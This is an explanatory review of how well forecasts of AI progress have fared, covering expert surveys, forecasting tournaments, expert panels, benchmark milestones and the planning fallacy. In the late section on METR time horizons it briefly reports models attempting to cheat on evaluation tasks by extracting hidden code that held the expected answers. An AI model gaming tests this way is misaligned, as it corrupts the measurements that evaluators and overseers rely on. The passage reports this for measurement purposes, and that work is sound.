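Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, looked for patterns in a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had compiled the database by searching the literature.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to one year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. When a prediction was about AI slightly below or far above human level, he used its date unchanged. This made the predictions comparable, but it treated the arrival of quite different machines as the same event.

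The predicted dates varied widely, often by 50 years, but many predictions looked a similar number of years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead. One popular explanation is that 20 years is soon enough to make the work sound important but late enough that nobody will check during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster weak evidence that forecasters prefer dates about that far away.

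They found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. For 55 predictions, they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, came from a spreadsheet mistake. It had suggested that expertise was useless for predicting AI. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than on, for example, a model or an argument. Brooks, Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups, depending on whether they had given reasons for a particular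 prediction. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong supplied new figures.

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People who had chosen to work on general intelligence expected it soonest, while other AI researchers were about half as likely to name a date 10 to 25 years away. Each group is small, so the exact percentages mean little. The original result and the follow-up, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), were both published before the correction.

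Armstrong and Sotala also compared the predictions with 15 that had already failed, and found similar time horizons. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because human-level AI had not arrived by 2012. Every prediction whose date had passed had therefore failed, and none could yet have been proved right.

The database isn't a fair sample of opinion either. Muehlhauser sorted 65 of the forecasts in an edited version of it and found that 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The people who collected the forecasts belonged to overlapping social circles, and they might have found different ones if they had known more machine learning researchers.

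### Asking the field directly

A survey can avoid that problem by starting from a list of people instead of a list of quotations, but its results still depend on who is on the list. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, noted that in an earlier survey, 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI, and only 29 came from a list of the field's most cited authors.

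Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, and elsewhere instead surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. They have run the survey three times with nearly the same questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the third.

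| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Even odds that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even odds that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

They call the first of these events "high-level machine intelligence" and the second "full automation of labor". For each event, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, then averaged the curves. The dates in the table are the years when the average curve reaches 50%.

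Most people invited did not reply, which could bias the results if those with strong views were more likely to answer. In 2016 Grace and colleagues compared respondents with 399 nonrespondents. The two groups were similar in region, but nonrespondents had more citations, an average of 4,528 compared with 2,741, and had been in the field about two and a half years longer. Among respondents, neither citations nor seniority predicted the dates they gave, so the effect on the results is probably small.

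### The milestones that can be checked

In 2016 Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower milestones and a few occupations. The next table lists ten of these whose progress is fairly easy to follow. The forecast date is again the year when the average curve reached 50%.

| Milestone | Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019, though not in that event | About on time |
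| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2022 | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019 | Partly met, early |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2022 | Robots gave slower demonstrations from 2024 | Late |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Large language models did so by about 2023 | About a year early |
| Assemble any LEGO set with general-purpose robot hardware | 2024 | No robot could by then | Late |
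| Outscore professional testers on all Atari games | 2025 | Agent57 did on the standard 57 games in 2020 | About five years early |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | ChatGPT and its successors did from 2022–23 | About three years early |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | Driverless freight runs began in Texas in 2025 | Still open |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 2034 | No known system | Still open |
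| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | DeepSeek's model scored 118 out of 120 on a past paper in 2025 | About 25 years early |

The Go forecast was about whether a program could win after playing about 50,000 games, Grace and colleagues' estimate of how many the champion Lee Sedol had played in his whole career. AlphaGo had probably played about 100 million games against itself. People often misreport the forecast as a failure to foresee AlphaGo, but respondents knew it had beaten Lee two months before the survey.

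By the forecast dates that have passed, AI had clearly reached four of seven milestones, arguably reached a fifth, StarCraft, and missed the two that required handling physical objects. This is a respectable result, since if researchers were perfectly calibrated, AI would reach about half of the milestones by the dates they gave even odds. But seven milestones are too few to show whether the forecasts were well calibrated, particularly when the essay and translation outcomes both depended on the same language models.

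Predictions about the Putnam, an undergraduate contest of hard problems with known solutions, were much further off. On average, 45 researchers expected AI to take until the middle of the century to match the best contestants. Forecasters in later tournaments also underestimated AI's progress on the International Mathematical Olympiad, but by less.

The 2023 respondents did no better on mathematics. They expected AI to need 27 years, until 2050, to be able to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. AI helped to solve the Riemann hypothesis three years after the survey. The question required a solution "without more input from humans", and Alpöge guided Claude's approach, so on a strict reading the milestone is only partly met, but the result still greatly surprised the field. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had used the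 same problem as an example of a breakthrough whose date nobody could sensibly predict, and had guessed from its age that a solution was not imminent. They advised allowing very wide margins of error, which would have helped the survey's respondents.

Whether a forecast counts as early or late sometimes depends on who grades it. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* has a similar table, which dates AI's ability to answer easily googled factual questions to 2022, a year after the forecast date. But Grace and colleagues' published average for that question was 7.2 years from 2016, or about 2023, which makes AI about a year early. Asterisk also counts the Atari milestone as unmet and describes it as beating the best human players, while the original question asked only about professional game testers.

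The researchers defined a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it within a year. This is a low version of the capability threshold, since nobody needs to have built the system. A respondent could argue that a laundry-folding system was feasible in 2022 but no laboratory had chosen to build it, and that claim would be hard to disprove.

### Asking for a year or a probability

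Grace and colleagues asked each timing question in two forms, which they assigned to respondents at random. Half of the respondents estimated the year by which an event would have a fixed chance of happening, such as 50%. The other half estimated the chance that it would happen within a fixed period, such as 20 years. Someone with settled beliefs would give consistent answers to both forms.

In the 2023 survey, respondents who supplied years gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, or by 2040, while the answers of those who supplied probabilities implied 34 years, or 2057. The published date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight because nobody knows which form of the question produces more accurate answers. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found the same effect in a separate 2019 survey of 296 researchers, where the horizons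 of people who supplied years were 57% shorter than those of people who supplied probabilities.

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is even larger, at 69 years in 2023. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents who got the occupation question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some may also have thought about when employers would use the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. Even specialists such as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, write that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability.

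A survey's forecast also depends on the method of averaging. Grace and colleagues reported that the 2016 respondents expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2049. Zhang and colleagues combined the same answers differently and got 2059.

### Thirteen years in fourteen months

The date AI researchers predicted for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then from 2060 to 2047 in the next 14 months. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during those 14 months, and Planned Obsolescence argues that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts.

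The third survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, so the shift could have come from a change in who answered. But Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had published at the original two conferences held much the same views as the rest. The form of the question was not responsible either, since even the 2023 respondents who supplied probabilities, the more cautious half, gave a shorter horizon than both halves combined had given in 2022.

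It is less clear what the respondents had learned. For the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, the forecast dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. If researchers had based their forecasts for general AI on such tasks, a 13-year shift would be hard to explain. More likely, ChatGPT changed their general impression of how fast the field was moving. That impression may have been right, but a date that can move so far in 14 months should not be treated as a precise estimate.

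In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described the 2023 survey as the latest large survey of experts, so these figures predate most of the recent progress in mathematics and software. The survey paper appeared in a journal in October 2025, but without a new round of questions.

### A field's opinion and a person's skill

Averages like these are good evidence of what a field believes and how its opinion varies. In 2016, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who took theirs in North America expected it in 74. At least one group must be badly wrong, which an average of the two would not show.

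Surveys are much less useful for identifying which researchers forecast well. In the 2023 survey, each person answered questions about only four of the narrower tasks, far too few to tell skill from luck, and the published results don't identify who gave which answer. The respondents are experts in building AI, but Grace and colleagues say they know of no reason to think these experts are unusually good at forecasting.

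Zhang and colleagues came closest to tracking how individuals' predictions changed. They resurveyed the 2016 respondents in 2019 and could match 49 people's answers. As a group, these researchers had moved their date for high-level machine intelligence from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change could be due to chance. In the same study, a newly recruited sample expected an AI-written bestseller by 2034, 25 years earlier than the 2016 respondents had predicted. Nobody has published a study of whether the 49 changed their minds after ChatGPT was released in 2022.

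## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Musk and Brooks gave no probabilities, and the surveys of AI researchers collected only a few from each person, so those records don't show how well calibrated anyone was. Among the records of AI forecasts, only those from forecasting tournaments and expert panels measure calibration directly. The organisers ask everyone the same questions, set the deadlines and resolution rules in advance, and record each person's answers.

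They can also compare AI experts with superforecasters. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. That tournament was about geopolitics, so it wasn't obvious that their skill would carry over to AI.

### Steinhardt's contest on benchmark scores

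In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid forecasters from the company Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on several benchmarks over the next four years. One was MATH, a set of problems from American high-school competitions. The best program at the time solved about 7% of them. The forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was about 13%, but by then a Google language model had reached 50%. For the same date they predicted 57% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, but the best score was about 68%.

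The forecasters assigned probabilities to a full range of possible scores, but they gave very little probability to scores as high as the actual result. Sarma and colleagues quote Steinhardt as saying that performance fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". MATH was only a few months old when the contest began, so the forecasters had almost no trend to extrapolate.

Accounts of the contest differ on whether AI experts would have done better. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. But Steinhardt based that comparison on his own earlier expectations and his impression of his colleagues, not on recorded forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that by the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters still underestimated progress. Steinhardt's predictions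 and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on one of the subjects. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants made forecasts alone, discussed them with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, and then joined mixed groups, where they debated again and could revise their forecasts. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030.

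By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
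| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Most of the tournament took place after the jump in MATH scores that had surprised Steinhardt's forecasters. The participants could have learned from it, but both groups still underestimated the pace of progress.

The Olympiad is a yearly contest of six very hard problems for the world's best school students. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, so they were about ten and five years too late. Since the event happened, their Brier terms are:

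Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

Domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

Someone who answered 50% would have had a Brier score of 0.25. The two groups' probabilities were far apart, though their Brier scores look similar. At fair odds on their own estimates, a superforecaster would have paid out about 42 to 1 and an expert about 11 to 1.

Comparing these terms with 0.25 is slightly unfair. Participants gave a range of years for the gold medal, but the event scored here, "gold by July 2025", takes its date from what actually happened, so this method always scores forecasters on an event that came true. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.33 on such events, because the true date would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the forecaster's range. Both groups also did far worse than 0.33.

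Four questions are also a very small sample, and these four are related because advances in language models raised all of the scores. If the correlation between them were 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 1.6 independent questions.

The evidence of excessive caution is stronger for the superforecasters than for the experts. If the four results were independent, a calibrated group would be as surprised as the superforecasters less than 1% of the time, and as surprised as the experts about 13% of the time (by Fisher's method). If all four amounted to a single surprise, those figures would be closer to the averages in the table, 10% and 25%. So the experts' results are consistent with good calibration and some bad luck. The superforecasters' results are harder to explain by bad luck, especially after Steinhardt's contest, although the two contests shared two benchmarks.

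On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture, where their median forecast was 60 times the actual amount.

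Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

But individual participants did not beat either of two very simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have predicted the AI benchmarks very badly, so its good overall score depends on the mix of questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That median may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but there was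 no sign that it beat extending the trend.

### The Metaculus crowd and a survey of optimists

In May 2023 Metaculus (2023) published an analysis of its own record on AI, partly to answer a claim that its crowd did little better than chance. The analysis covered 64 resolved yes-or-no questions and 88 on which users predicted a number or date. On the yes-or-no questions, the crowd's median forecast had a Brier score of 0.207. A second forecast, which gives more weight to users with good records and moves the result away from 50%, scored 0.182.

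Metaculus compared these scores with 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time, which is a low standard. If the AI questions resolved yes about as often as Metaculus questions in general, someone who knew only that base rate could have scored 0.21. The crowd's median was hardly better than that, though the weighted forecast was still clearly better.

The analysis also left open whether the crowd was well calibrated. When Metaculus simulated the 64 questions assuming the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The crowd's record was therefore compatible with perfect calibration, but 64 questions were too few to rule out a moderate bias.

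The crowd did better on numbers and dates. Metaculus scored these with a rule that treats a forecast as a series of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each possible threshold, and averages their Brier scores. The crowd scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the permitted range. That gap is very unlikely to be luck, but an even spread is again easy to beat, because it gives absurd values the same chance as sensible ones. The questions also covered company funding, export bans and research trends, so the scores don't isolate skill at predicting what AI can do.

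More recently, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress during 2025 and attracted 421 forecasters, mostly through social media and its newsletter. They expected unusually fast progress. Half thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

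| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The forecasters were too optimistic about the software test SWE-bench Verified, about right on two of these benchmarks and too pessimistic on the other two. Their forecasts were much better than those in the 2022 tournament, but the task was easier. They were forecasting only a year ahead, and OpenAI had already announced a model that scored 24% on FrontierMath when the organisers updated the survey's reference figures.

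The survey also had questions about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

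People who expected human-level machines before 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. On this evidence, a good one-year forecasting record doesn't help much in choosing between short and long timelines.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a fixed panel about AI every month, and plans to continue through 2028. The panel has 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. For many quantities, panelists estimate a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. If they are well calibrated, about half of the outcomes should fall between those two percentiles.

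| Quantity | Recent level | Median expert's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, 2030 | 0.27% (late 2024) | 20% |
| Share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine that engage with AI, 2030 | 3% (2022) | 30% |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 4.1% (late 2024) | 18% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | – | 25% |

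The robotaxi forecast now looks ambitious. Waymo gave about 150,000 paid rides a week when the 0.27% figure was calculated and gives more than 500,000 now. If the whole market has stayed the same size, self-driving cars provide just under 1% of trips. Their share would have to more than double every year to reach 20% in 2030.

The experts' median forecast for 2027, 7.3%, looks less likely to prove right, because the share would have to grow about eightfold in a year. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also works on the panel, explains why he forecast only 2.2%. He assumed that the share would double each year and that city-by-city regulation would keep it from growing faster. Growth since 2024 has been slightly slower than even he assumed. He thought his forecast was most likely to prove too low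 if Musk turned a large number of existing Teslas into robotaxis at once, which has not happened.

For drugs, the panel predicted the share of new-drug sales that would come from drugs discovered with AI methods that became available after 2022. Read literally, that wording excludes the psoriasis pill zasocitinib, which Nimbus identified in 2020. A molecule chosen in 2023 would normally be approved in 2034 or 2035, so qualifying drugs would have only a few years to reach a quarter of new-drug sales by 2040. A quarter of the experts forecast 50% or more, and another quarter forecast less than 10%.

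The forecast about scientific papers is about how widely researchers engage with AI, so the share could reach 30% even if AI contributed to few important results.

Disagreement of this size is typical of the panel. Murphy and colleagues calculate that differences between experts account for 51% of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. A single median doesn't show either source of variation. Profession doesn't explain the disagreement, since economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers as groups.

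### The rapid-progress question

The panel's most quoted early result, and its most misleading, concerned how fast AI would progress by 2030. Murphy and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, and the first version of their paper reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid one. In that scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself.

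The experts had estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the closest match in December 2030, not how likely each scenario was. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 45% of the vote in a two-person race may think the candidate has almost no chance of winning. Similarly, an expert could be certain that progress will be slow and still write 23% for the rapid scenario, because some colleagues will see things differently.

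A smaller problem was that a vote for the rapid scenario would not mean that everything in its description had come true. A panelist in 2030 might choose it as the closest of the three even if AI had not cured any cancers.

After critics pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario and 28% to choose the slow one. The institute can still score those predictions against the actual votes in 2030, but nobody can convert them into the probability that the original report seemed to give.

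### Benchmark forecasts overtaken in 2026

Many of the panel's forecasts won't resolve until 2030 or later, but AI has already overtaken some of them. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by 2030, and only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. In 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest tier. A model that scores this high has almost certainly passed 75% on the easier tiers, four years ahead of the median forecast.

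The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete four times out of five. METR measures that length by the time a human expert would need, and the model may finish much faster.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

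That result had passed the public's forecast and was only 18 minutes short of the experts'. Time horizons had doubled slightly less than twice a year since 2019, and faster more recently. Even at the slower rate, the record would pass 3.4 hours in about a month, so the experts and superforecasters were very probably too pessimistic.

It has become harder to say by how much. METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer to a task. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI research and development were also getting harder to measure. By then METR had added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these, models had to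 design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecast about the original, more clearly defined software tasks can therefore be too pessimistic even if AI is not ready to do a researcher's whole job.

An individual forecast ran into the same limits. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence and now works at METR, predicted AI models' time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a figure between 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In May METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons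 of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Nearly all of Cotra's range was above that limit, so the original test could show that her forecast was too low only if a model exceeded the forecast by a very wide margin.

The panel also predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark comparing the forecasts of the two. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. In February 2026 superforecasters still had a large lead on questions taken from prediction platforms, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). By July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a system from Cassi AI had moved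 slightly ahead of them on those questions, and several systems were statistically level with them overall.

All three dates look too late, although the forecasts are still open because matching superforecasters doesn't count as beating them. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but some of its objections are sound. The superforecasters last gave their predictions in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty, but the adjustment becomes less reliable as the human forecasts get older. It also tests many systems, which raises the chance that one will come out ahead by luck. The institute acknowledges that the human forecasts are old and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

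### The Riemann hypothesis as a forecast outcome

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts of the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters answered the survey. For 2030, the median expert gave a 20.4% chance and the median superforecaster 20.5%. On 20 November 2026, about 14 months after the survey closed, Levent Alpöge released the proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems.

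Events given a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so the forecast wasn't necessarily wrong. The timing was more surprising, because a 20% chance spread evenly over the period to the end of 2030 puts only about 5% in the first 14 months. The experts knew that official recognition takes at least two years, so they may have been thinking of a proof by the end of 2028, which would raise the figure to about 8%.

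That delay also means the question has not resolved. The Clay institute recognises a solution only after it has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. The panel's rules also call for five specialists to judge whether AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI. Alpöge's proof has a good chance of passing that test, because Claude did much of the work on a problem that mathematicians had long failed to solve. The Lean community, which maintains the software that checked every step, certified the proof the day after its release.

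If a journal publishes the proof in 2027, the Clay institute could recognise it in 2029. But the institute took seven years to recognise the solution of the Poincaré conjecture, the only precedent available to Mayland, and a similar delay would run past 2030. The forecasters' scores depend on how long recognition takes.

| Forecast for 2030 | Brier term if recognised by the end of 2030 | Brier term if recognised later |
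|---|---|---|
| Median expert, 20.4% | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Median superforecaster, 20.5% | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Mayland, 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Mayland would do better than the median panelist if the Clay institute acts in time and worse if it doesn't, even though the mathematics would be the same. His forecast for 2027 shows this more clearly. He gave only 2%, because a solution would have needed to appear before the end of 2025 to complete the two-year wait. He will almost certainly get a nearly perfect score for that forecast, although AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before the deadline.

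The biggest influence on Mayland's forecast for 2030 was Demis Hassabis's statement at the beginning of 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium Prize problem. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype or useful information, and he gave it enough weight to reach 40%, about twice the panel's median. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from Anthropic, a few months after the date Hassabis had suggested.

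## Why products came late and test results came early

Most promises about AI products and their wide use were not met on time, while most of the probabilities people gave for test scores and mathematical results were too low. Five explanations are worth testing: who makes the forecasts, how many steps a product needs, how rare its failures must be, how easily people can check the work, and how slowly laws and organisations change. They could all be partly right.

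### Who makes the forecasts

An executive who predicts an early date can attract investors, recruits and press attention, and often loses little by missing it. Tournament organisers pay forecasters for accuracy, so executives and tournament forecasters would give different dates even if they knew the same things.

Headlines can be wildly optimistic without anyone lying if reporters mostly quote the most optimistic companies. Suppose a product will take eight years to develop, and ten companies make honest estimates that scatter around eight years with a standard deviation of three years. The lowest of the ten will be about 4.6 years too low on average, so the most optimistic company will typically promise the product in a little over three years. If reporters mostly quote that company, the whole industry will look foolish, although its average estimate was right.

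But selection can't explain why the same people make opposite mistakes. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters competing for the same prizes underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and overestimated progress in clean hydrogen and carbon capture. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had no product to promote, yet they predicted the Putnam result about 25 years too late and laundry folding too early. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was similarly uneven. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but says his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong even in direction, as he has conceded.

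Selection probably explains much of why the famous promises look so bad, but little of the difference between products and tests.

### Plans with many steps

Suppose a company can launch a robotaxi service on time only if the software, cars, depots, insurance and permit are all ready. If each has an 80% chance of being ready, independently of the others, the chance that all five are ready is 0.8⁵, or 33%. A manager who checks them one by one will find that each is likely to be ready, even though the launch will probably be late. If delays shared a cause, the chance of launching on time would be higher than 33%, but never above 80%.

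The chances combine in the opposite way for test scores, because forecasting questions are usually about the best score by any model, so only one laboratory has to succeed. If five laboratories each have an independent 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Someone who considers the laboratories one at a time can easily underestimate this.

People also expect their own projects to go to plan even when they know that most similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) tested it on university students in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, first asking 37 of them when they would submit their honours theses.

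| Assumption | Average prediction | Share who finished by their own date |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 days | 11% |
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 30% |
| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 days | 49% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, excluding four who had still not finished two semesters later. Still, students who predicted later dates generally did finish later (a correlation of 0.77).

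People can give optimistic dates even when they aren't trying to make a good impression. In a second study, Buehler and his colleagues told some students that they would compare the predictions with the results, and these students were just as optimistic as the rest. On average, students were 74% sure of finishing an academic project by the date they gave, but only 37% did. However, the students had far less to gain from optimism than a chief executive does.

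When students in a third study thought aloud while predicting, 71% of their thoughts were about their plans and 3% were about what might go wrong. In a fourth study, the researchers reminded students how close to the deadline they had finished earlier assignments. The reminder alone barely helped. When students also had to describe how the new assignment could go the same way, their predictions were right on average, but their individual errors were as large as before because some now predicted dates that were too late.

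In the last study, students expected to take 5.5 days to finish their work and took 6.8, while other students looking on predicted 8.5. This resembles the AI record, in which companies predicted dates that were too early for their own products and outsiders predicted dates that were too late for laboratories' test results. The parallel is imperfect because Buehler and colleagues don't expect onlookers always to predict too late a date, and the tournament forecasters were onlookers to hydrogen projects too.

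### Rare failures

A system that gets 98% on a very hard test is impressive, but a car that crashed on 2% of its trips would be unusable. Showing that failures are rare takes an enormous amount of testing. If a car has a probability p of failing on each mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a company needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

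(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small

So if nothing has gone wrong in n trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

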